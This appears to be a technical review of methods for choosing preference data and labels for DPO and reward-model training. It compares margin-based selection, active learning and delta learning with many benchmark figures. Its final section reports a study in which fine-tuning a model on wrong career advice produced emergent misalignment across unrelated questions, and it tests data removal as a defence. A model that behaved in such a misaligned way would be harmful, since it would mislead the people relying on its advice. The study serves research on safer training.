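Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They reason that, among pairs the model orders correctly, the weight is highest when the margin is close to 0. They scored four datasets with an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model, kept 10% of each and trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B on the result. They tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts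 with a baseline model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%, and about equal to or higher than with the full dataset.

The argument assumes that margins are never negative, but the procedure ranks pairs by signed margin, so the most negative come first. If the scoring model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, it disagrees with the label on every selected pair. One of the paper's experiments suggests that the pairs with the lowest margins are poor training data. Reward models trained on the lowest 5% of SHP, a set of human preferences, scored 62.8% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. Qi and colleagues did not train on a random 5%, so some of the drop may come from halving the data.

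In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead recommend selecting pairs with large margins, because labels are noisy. Suppose an annotator's label depends on the true difference in quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise reverses the label 2% of the time when the true difference is 2, and 42% of the time when it is 0.2. These reversals shrink the learned rewards towards zero, and selecting pairs with large margins counteracts the shrinkage.

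Their method, BeeS, combines two margins. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 random pairs supplies the implicit margin, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the external one. BeeS cuts off extreme values, rescales each margin to a number between 0 and 1, and treats the results as independent probabilities that the label is right:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}} + (1-p_{\text{ex}})(1-p_{\text{im}})}.$$

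Two values of 0.9 give 0.99. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, the same as two values of 0.6, so one low margin largely cancels a high one.

Deng and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of each ranking. The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH (dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback (the GPT-4 ratings described earlier).

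| Pairs kept | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin, largest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, largest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
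| Both combined (BeeS) | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative margins, or on those with margins near zero, gave worse results than training on random pairs on all three datasets. Selecting pairs with large margins from a single source did not always work either, as the implicit margin failed on TL;DR and the external margin did slightly worse than random on HH. Training loss fell as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive, so the model learned reversed preferences easily.

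*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also finds that UltraFeedback pairs with large score gaps train better models than pairs with small gaps. However, it claims that small-gap pairs are worth keeping if the training method treats them differently.

### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, give a different reason for dropping difficult pairs: the pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the data in half at random, trains a model with DPO on each half and measures its loss on the other half. After three such splits, it averages each pair's three losses, keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest averages and trains on them from easiest to hardest.

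Since the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, the pairs with the lowest loss are those with the largest implicit margins. Selective DPO therefore uses nearly the same ranking as the implicit part of BeeS, with a looser cut-off and a different explanation.

On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues' method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1% for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. They took the ordinary DPO figures from an earlier paper and did not include a model trained on a random half of the pairs in this comparison. They acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers.

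They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs to test whether these were just mislabelled, and this did not help. But if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong, so the test rules out only that most of them were wrong. The test also used a small dataset with relatively clean labels, whereas hard pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors. Better evidence for their view is that reversing only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised the win rates of Mistral and Llama by just 0.3 and 0.9 points.

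The evidence that capacity matters comes mainly from a comparison of three sizes of Qwen2.5. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues estimated these percentages by fitting curves to win rates from ten runs per size.

### Keeping the middle of the range

Very large margins may also be a poor choice. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 5,000 pairs by influence, the dot product of each pair's DPO gradient with the average gradient of a validation set. They then continued training two small models on the lowest, middle and highest thirds.

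Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence raised the loss on held-out pairs. Training on the highest third lowered the loss at first and then raised it, because the model's margins grew on a few pairs but shrank on many others. Only the middle third lowered it steadily. The highest-influence pairs may have fitted the validation set too closely.

Influence takes many hours to compute even for small models, so the LossDiff-IRM rule replaces it with two scores that need no gradients. The first is the implicit margin, and the second is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation pairs. The rule keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both scores.

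The table gives win rates against each model's SFT version on the AlpacaEval prompts, with 64% of the training pairs kept.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Pairs that LossDiff-IRM discarded | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |

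GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen, which supports the paper's claim that a pair's value depends on the model. Other results suggest this dependence is limited. Gao and colleagues found that several models learned pairs in a similar order, and Qi and colleagues got similar results when they computed margins with three model families.

### Scoring all the answers to a prompt

Some datasets have several answers per prompt, which allows a selector to score the prompt as a whole. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample $n$ answers from the model to be trained, score them with a reward model and compute

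$$\text{PVar} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and preference variance (PVar) measures how far the predicted preferences are from an even split. If five answers score 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, PVar is 0.09. If they score 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, PVar rises to 0.14, although the gap between the best and worst scores is the same.

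Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$, where PVar is computed from the model's implicit rewards. This is an upper limit, so a high variance does not guarantee a large gradient, and the variance must fall eightfold to halve the limit. The result also appears to assume that labels follow the model's own preferences. At the first step of DPO, every implicit margin is 0, so the variance and the limit are also 0, but the gradient of an externally labelled pair usually is not.

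In the main tests, each preference pair consisted of the model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on the half of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2, compared with 34.9 for a random half. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with models, the figures were 36.2 and 33.6. On two other datasets, selecting by variance beat selecting by the largest score gap with each of three reward models, by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

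They also trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, which they describe as human, although GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave 34.3, against 32.5 for the full dataset. They did not test a random 10% for comparison. Computing the variance needs no preference labels, so it could also be used to choose which pairs to label.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends selecting prompts whose answers have high scores with low variance. The map plots each prompt by the average and variance of its answers' scores, which can come from a judge, a reward model or a comparison with a reference answer. Lee and colleagues set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance, then keep the half of the rest with the higher average scores. A prompt with two answers rated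 9 and 8 out of 10 would probably qualify, while one with answers rated 3 and 2 would not, even though the margin is the same.

They trained Llama 3 8B on a third of UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates.

| Prompts kept | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| High variance | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Low variance, low average | 11.6 | 5.2 |
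| Low variance, high average | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Full dataset | 18.2 | 17.5 |

With SimPO, neither criterion was enough alone. Selecting only by average score gave 4.8, and selecting only for low variance gave 6.3. The gains did not hold in every setting. Mistral 7B trained with DPO did no better on AlpacaEval with the recommended third than with a random third, and on a smaller dataset with human labels, all the differences were below a point.

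### Requiring several criteria to agree

An overall preference can hide disagreement between criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found such explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback. They assume that each pair has a label for only one criterion, train a small reward model for each criterion, and use the other criteria's models to check the label.

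For a pair labelled on criterion $k$, let $\Delta_{k'}$ be the margin on another criterion $k'$, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The preference divergence is

$$\text{PD} = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \Delta_{k'}.$$

If a pair labelled for helpfulness has margins of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 on three other criteria, its divergence is −1.1, the negative of the margins' sum. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative divergence, where the criteria agree most strongly, which amounts to choosing pairs with large external margins from several sources at once. Because reward models tend to favour long answers, the method also balances answer lengths in the reward models' training data and adds a length penalty.

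Trained on a selected 30% of UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.1, compared with 19.6 for random selection, 23.3 for selection by a single reward model and 21.1 for the full set of conflicting labels. In versions of the data with more conflicts, the win rate fell to 16.4 with the full set and 24.7 with the selected pairs. Models trained on the pairs with the highest divergence did worse than the model before preference training.

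### What reconciles the results and what does not

The next table lists each rule's results for 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for length, except that Lee and colleagues report an AlpacaEval win rate with no stated adjustment. The starting models and training recipes differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

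| Pairs kept | Share kept | Random | Selected | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest implicit margins (Qi and colleagues) | 10% | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Largest combined margins (Deng and colleagues) | 10% | 12.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Lowest held-out loss (Gao and colleagues) | 50% | – | 24.9 | 18.2 |
| Highest preference variance (Guo and colleagues) | 50% | 34.9 | 36.2 | – |
| Similar, high-quality answers (Lee and colleagues) | 33% | 13.5 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
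| Agreement between criteria (Zhang and colleagues) | 30% | 19.6 | 26.1 | 21.1 |

Label noise explains why removing pairs with strongly negative margins usually helps, and helps more when labels conflict more. It does not explain Qi and colleagues' results. Their procedure selects pairs with the most negative implicit margins first, yet it slightly beat random selection on UltraFeedback. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, training on the most negative pairs gave 37.0, compared with 82.9 for random pairs. The two experiments used different scoring models, target models and budgets, but nobody has tested which of these differences reverses the result.

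**The source of the margin** explains some of the conflict, because different sources can give small margins to different pairs. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins, but a strong one between implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The pairs from Lee and colleagues' low-variance prompts have small external margins, so they may not be the pairs that Qi and colleagues select.

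**Model size** affects how much data to discard. Gao and colleagues' results are evidence of this, and so are those for BeeS. Compared with training on the full data, BeeS raised the length-adjusted win rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 39.7 to 46.2, but that of the 14B version only from 50.0 to 50.2. Size cannot explain the disagreement in the table, because all the models there have 8 billion parameters.

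Selecting pairs helps less with **on-policy answers**, which the model being trained wrote itself, but it still helps. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, BeeS beat random selection by 7.3 points on UltraFeedback's original answers and by 4.9 on the model's own answers. When the model wrote new answers in each of three rounds of DPO, keeping a selected quarter of the pairs per round raised the final length-adjusted win rate from 44.5 to 48.5, but there was no comparison with a random quarter.

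On-policy answers might also explain why high variance helped Guo and colleagues and hurt Lee and colleagues. In the original UltraFeedback, a high-variance prompt may have a terrible answer from a weak model, and a better model learns little from rejecting an answer it would never write. But this explanation is incomplete, because Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the largest external margins beat random pairs on the original answers too, by 16.6 to 12.3. BeeS keeps the pairs with the very largest margins and LossDiff-IRM discards them, and it is unclear which is better.

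### Checking margins and noise in a new dataset

Given these conflicts, a developer should test the rules on the data at hand before choosing one:

1. Split the pairs into two random halves and train a small model with DPO on each. Use each model to compute implicit margins for the other half, so that no model scores pairs it trained on.
2. Compute external margins with a reward model that had no part in labelling the data. Check whether either margin mostly follows the difference in answer length.
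3. Group the pairs by whether both margins are positive, both are negative or the two disagree. Put pairs with both margins close to zero in a separate group.
4. Have people relabel about 100 random pairs from each group without seeing the original labels. If 40 of the 100 labels are wrong, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues give an example of what to look for: on a question that asks for a singer's name, the one correct answer had a lower rating than two wrong ones.
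5. Correct or remove groups with many wrong labels. If the labels in a negative group are mostly right, treat its pairs as hard and test whether the model can learn from them.
6. Set any cut-offs as percentiles, because the scale of a margin depends on the model and on $\beta$. A log-probability difference of 20 gives a margin of 2 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 0.2 when it is 0.01. *P²-DPO* (2026), which covers models that handle images, keeps the central 95% of 5,733 pairs by the difference in the reference model's log-probabilities. Those differences had a standard deviation of only 0.094, so a fixed cut-off of 2 would have removed almost nothing.
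7. Train on equal numbers of pairs with small, middling and large margins, and on a random set of the same size, with at least three seeds each. Compare the models using a judge that did not score the pairs, and adjust for length.

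## Choosing which comparisons to pay for

Selecting among labelled pairs saves nothing on annotation. Active learning can, by predicting which comparisons will be worth their price before anyone makes them.

### The annotation loop

*CoAct* (2026) defines active preference learning as a loop that starts from a pool of prompts and an initial set of labelled pairs:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Generate several answers to each one.
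3. Score the possible pairs and choose which to label.
4. Buy a label for each chosen pair from a person or a judge model.
5. Update the model with the new labels, and start again.

Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and most methods label only one or a few of them. Choosing pairs well cannot make up for poor candidates. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that a model may never generate a good answer if it gives that answer a very low probability. In that case, nobody can label the answer.

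### Rules for choosing pairs

Some rules need only the language model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, rank prompts by predictive entropy, which they estimate from $M$ sampled answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(y^{(m)} \mid x).$$

Entropy is low when the model gives nearly the same answer every time, as when asked for the capital of France, and high when its answers vary, as when asked to suggest a name for a café. But a café can have many good names, so high entropy does not mean that the model is unsure which answers people prefer. The sum inside $\log \pi$ also grows with every token, so the formula gives higher scores to prompts with long answers.

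A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty gives a more direct signal. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, train an ensemble of 20 small networks on the embeddings of a frozen reward model. The networks start from different random parameters, so they tend to agree on familiar kinds of answer and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The mean of their scores is the estimated reward $r(y)$, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty $u(y)$. With a constant $c$ that sets the width, the reward plausibly lies between $L(y) = r(y) - c\,u(y)$ and $U(y) = r(y) + c\,u(y)$. The chance that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ then lies between

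$$\sigma\big(L(a) - U(b)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma\big(U(a) - L(b)\big).$$

Because the networks share the same embeddings, they can all be confidently wrong about a difference that the embeddings miss.

Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, chooses the pairs that most shrink the uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights $\theta$, and let $z$ be the difference between the features of two answers. The labels bought so far carry the information

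$$H = \sum_{s} \sigma'(z_s^\top \theta)\, z_s z_s^\top,$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.018 for a pair with a margin of 4, so a label on the even pair carries about 14 times as much information. D-optimal design picks the pair that most increases the determinant of $H$. If $H$ has 4 units of information about one feature and 1 about another, its determinant is 4. Another unit about the well-known feature raises it to 5, and a unit about the other raises it to 8, so the rule picks the second feature. G-optimal design instead reduces the largest uncertainty about any single pair, measured by $z^\top H^{-1} z$.

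Dueling bandit algorithms treat candidate answers as options and learn only which of two wins each comparison. Most try to find the best option while wasting few comparisons on bad ones. Double Thompson sampling (DTS), for example, draws a random score for each answer from that answer's plausible range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then repeats the draw until a different answer scores highest, and compares the two.

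### Accurate rewards and good answers

Learning the reward accurately and finding the best answer can require different labels. Suppose a prompt has three answers, with these estimates from an ensemble:

| Answer | Mean reward | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 to 1.8 |

The ranges for the rewards give a range for the outcome of each comparison:

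| Comparison | Lowest chance that the first wins | Highest chance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| A against C | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| B against C | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

To learn the reward, a selector would compare B with C, because that result is the hardest to predict. InfoMax, which selects the pair with the widest range, makes this choice. To find the best answer, the selector would compare A with B, because C is very unlikely to beat A. MaxMinLCB, a dueling bandit rule, chooses this pair. It takes the answer with the best worst-case result and pairs it with the rival that produces that result.

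DPO may learn most from a clear difference between answers, so neither choice is necessarily the best for it. Melikidze and colleagues propose two other rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest possible chance of a win, which is A against C. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws random scores from the plausible ranges and pairs the highest-scoring answer from one draw with the lowest-scoring answer from another.

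### What the theory guarantees

Optimal design considers how wide the uncertainty about a pair is but ignores whether it affects the ranking. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from this objection. If a pair has an estimated margin of 3 with an uncertainty of 2 either way, people almost certainly prefer the first answer, and another label would change nothing. If the margin is 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the order is still open. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the highest value of

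$$D(z) - |z^\top \hat\theta|,$$

where $D(z)$ is the uncertainty about the margin and $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate of the weights. The two pairs score −1 and 0.4, so the rule buys a label for the closer one.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than G-optimal design when a few pairs are much harder than the rest. Suppose 100 pairs depend on 100 separate features, and 99 have a true margin of 1 while one has a margin of 0.1. G-optimal design spreads its labels almost evenly until it resolves the hard pair, so it needs on the order of $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels. The greedy rule needs on the order of $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and Zhao and Jun prove the comparison only for cases of this form.

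Their general guarantee covers a more elaborate algorithm. With a probability that the user chooses, it orders every pair in the pool correctly, and the main term in the number of labels is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z} \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta^*)^2}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true weights, $\lambda$ is each pair's share of the labels, and $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting information per label. Halving a pair's true margin quadruples its ratio. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit for any method with the same reliability. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, their main term is at most 1.2 times that limit if no true margin is above 2, but it could reach 19 times the limit if margins go up to 5.

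The proof assumes that the features are fixed, the reward is linear in them, the labels follow the logistic formula exactly and no pair is a true tie. It also treats repeated labels on the same pair as independent, although the same annotator would probably repeat the earlier answer. The confidence bound fails for data chosen in response to earlier labels, so the algorithm ends by buying a new label for every comparison from its main phase. The proof does not cover a language model whose answers change as it trains.

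In tests on existing human labels from HH, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear reward model on embeddings from Gemma 2 2B. They also used this reward model to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. According to two independent reward models, the greedy rule led to better choices than the other methods, though some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun do not determine how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

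### Delta learning

A comparison costs least when its result is predictable enough that nobody has to label it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose pairing a small model's answer with an even smaller model's answer and marking the first as preferred. The label will sometimes be wrong, but the larger model is better on average. They argue that a model trained with DPO can learn from the difference even if both answers are worse than what it already writes.

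A test with bold headings isolates the effect. Llama 3.2 3B originally used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond either example, which is useful when the preferred answers are more correct but harmful when they only reflect a stylistic habit.

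Geng and colleagues then simplified the Tulu 3 recipe, in which GPT-4o rates strong models' answers to 271,000 prompts for about $10,000. They replaced the answers and ratings with pairs of answers from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tulu 3 across 11 benchmarks. Any method that requires paid labels for general-purpose prompts should therefore have to beat this simpler recipe.

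### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues made that comparison using about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with answers to each from 30 models ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. For each batch of 64 prompts, the ensemble estimated the rewards, a rule picked one pair of answers per prompt, Qwen3 235B labelled the pair, and they trained the ensemble on the labelled pairs. They then used each finished dataset to train the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model.

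The delta learning baseline always labels Qwen3 32B's answer as preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's. The MaxMin baseline has the judge rate all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. The last two columns show gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO figure is an average over GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and the reward model figure is from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

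| Rule | Answers rated per prompt | Mean rating, preferred / rejected | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 / 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.9 / 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.9 / 4.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 / 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.9 / 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
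| Delta learning | 0 | 4.5 / 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The three established rules did worse than random selection for DPO. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, as intended, but paired them with others almost as good. InfoMax mostly chose answers from small, erratic models because the quality of those answers was hard to predict. This didn't harm the reward model, but it gave DPO mediocre answers to imitate. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired good answers with bad ones, and DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than DPO on 60,000 random pairs. The paper's claim to match other methods with a sixth of the labels is based on this result. The saving was smaller for reward models, whose performance kept improving until about 40,000 pairs.

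The figures for the active rules are probably somewhat too high, because Melikidze and colleagues tuned the rules' settings on the same benchmarks. In five repeat runs, DPO gains averaged 11.4 for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, both more than twice the gain from random selection. Reward model gains averaged 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the gain from random selection in the table, though the runs may not have used the settings tuned for reward models.

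Delta learning, which used no labels, gave a larger DPO gain than both active rules on all four sets of prompts in the study. Much of its lead came from AlpacaEval 2. Without that test, the average gains on UltraFeedback prompts were 8.3 points for DRTS, 7.7 for delta learning and 3.6 for random selection. Delta learning was much worse for training reward models, perhaps because its pairs always compared the same two models. It also did worse than random selection when SimPO or IPO, another preference-learning method, replaced DPO. With SimPO, random selection gained 16.6 points and DRTS 18.1, so the choice of pairs mattered much less.

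The method needs fewer labels because it generates more answers. Generating 30 answers per prompt took about 600 GPU hours, compared with 32 for the active learning loop. A pool of only the five largest and five smallest models did nearly as well as the full pool, while the 15 largest alone did much worse.

### Choosing prompts before writing answers

When a reward model supplies the labels, generating answers can take more compute than labelling them. BeeS, the method of Deng and colleagues, must generate and score answers to every prompt before discarding any. DOTA, from *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by choosing prompts in rounds and generating answers only for the chosen ones.

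DOTA scores a pair of answers by the size of the gradient it would produce, on the theory that a large gradient means the model has not yet learned the preference. Calculating this exactly also requires the reference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the current and reference models stay close in online training, so they drop the reference model and use only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the current model. This measure, which they call preference perplexity, takes one forward pass instead of a gradient computation.

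DOTA reportedly cut total computation by a factor of three on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, with no loss in performance over 13 tasks. Using a random third of the prompts would reduce the computation for generation and training by about as much, so DOTA's value depends on how much it outperforms training on such a subset. Wrong labels can also produce large gradients, and DOTA's labels are only as accurate as its reward model.

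### Where random selection did as well

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes all the candidate answers. Their rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They applied it to Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The same judge labelled the training pairs and compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

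Their results cover 27 combinations of model, prompts and judge, with three runs each. The table shows how often random selection had the higher average win rate and how often average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 9 points.

| Judge | Combinations | Random had higher win rate | Large accuracy drops, random | Large accuracy drops, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
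| Skywork (strong reward model) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Beaver (safety reward model) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 6 | 3 |

Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection, and with the GPT-5 judges it was worse every time. It also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 for random selection.

Active selection helped most clearly for Gemma 2B on harmlessness prompts. With random selection, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while with active selection it hardly changed. The spread between runs was larger than these averages, so one or two collapsed runs probably account for each drop. On UltraFeedback prompts with Skywork as judge, Gemma's accuracy fell by more than 9 points under both methods, so active selection does not reliably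 prevent collapse.

Win rates could hide these failures. In one run with Beaver, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%.

### Rules, candidate answers and evaluations

In both studies, standard uncertainty rules did no better than random selection for DPO. The studies disagree about rules that select for large differences. Oh and colleagues' rule does this in its last step, but it measures the difference by implicit margin, while DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate reward model. Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins correlate only weakly with a reward model's margins. Implicit margins are also all zero when DPO starts.

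The candidate answers probably matter at least as much. A pool of models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters produces terrible answers as well as excellent ones, so a selector can find pairs whose scores differ by nearly three points on a five-point scale. Several answers from one model are likely to be much more alike. Removing the small models from ActiveUltraFeedback's pool sharply reduced the benefit, which directly supports this explanation. Which candidates are best may also change during training. Sun et al. (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, divide preference training into an early stage that benefits from diverse data and a later one that benefits from high-quality data.

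Differences in evaluation affect the size of the gains but probably not their direction. Even with AlpacaEval 2 excluded, DRTS gained more than twice as much as random selection, and Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage with any judge they used on more than one set of prompts. A decisive test would run DRTS on one model's own samples and the entropy rule on the 30-model pool, which neither study did.

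*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) suggests that active selection can work on a model's own answers. At Google DeepMind, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained by conventional reinforcement learning with 200,000. The algorithm uses an ensemble to guide the choice of answers, but it also updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels and changes the training rule to prevent collapse. The baseline collected all its labels on the starting model's answers, so the tenfold reduction in labels reflects several improvements together. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and also judged the results. The paper's forecast of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

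### When labels come from scarce experts

When labels are expensive, the extra computing time matters little. Suppose a GPU costs $4 an hour, and a medical specialist who charges $150 an hour needs ten minutes per comparison. The extra 172 seconds per cycle in Oh and colleagues' test would cost about $0.19, compared with $25 for a single label. Even a 1% saving in labels would cover the computing cost, but the rule they tested did not achieve it.

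Using experts also changes which pairs are worth paying to label. When one answer is much better than the other, a cheap judge, or just the size of the models, can often identify it. An expert's time is better spent on pairs where cheap labels are unreliable and the correct choice matters, such as two fluent treatment plans that differ in one dose. *CoAct* buys labels for some pairs and lets the model label others itself. Delta learning is riskier in a specialised field, because the larger model may be no more accurate there than the smaller one.

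Experts disagree with one another, so the choice of annotator also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a form of D-optimal design that chooses the comparison and the annotator together. If a cardiologist and a general practitioner are both available, the method can send each pair to the one whose label would be more informative. Experts also label pairs in batches and may return them days later, so a selector has to avoid filling a batch with near-copies of the same uncertain case.

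The evidence for savings on expert labels is still indirect. ActiveUltraFeedback, *Random Is Hard to Beat* and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* all used models as annotators, and Zhao and Jun reused existing labels from a general dataset. A developer should therefore spend part of the expert budget on randomly chosen pairs, using half to train a random-selection baseline and half as a test set. Actively chosen pairs cannot serve as the test set because they over-represent the kinds of pairs the selector is designed to pick.

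## Removing examples that would teach unwanted behaviour

Developers can also use the scores that identify helpful examples to identify those that would make a model less honest, less safe or otherwise worse in character. They then leave these examples out of the training set.

The simplest tool is a content filter, a judge or classifier that checks each example and removes those with harmful text. This catches openly dangerous answers, but because it rates the text and not what a model learns from it, it can miss ordinary-looking examples that weaken the model's safety training.

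### Harmful text and harmful effects

Examples that look equally bad can also do very different amounts of harm. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and had a judge rate its answers to 44 other questions. They then used different methods to remove a fifth of the data and retrained the model, with 12 runs per method.

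| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

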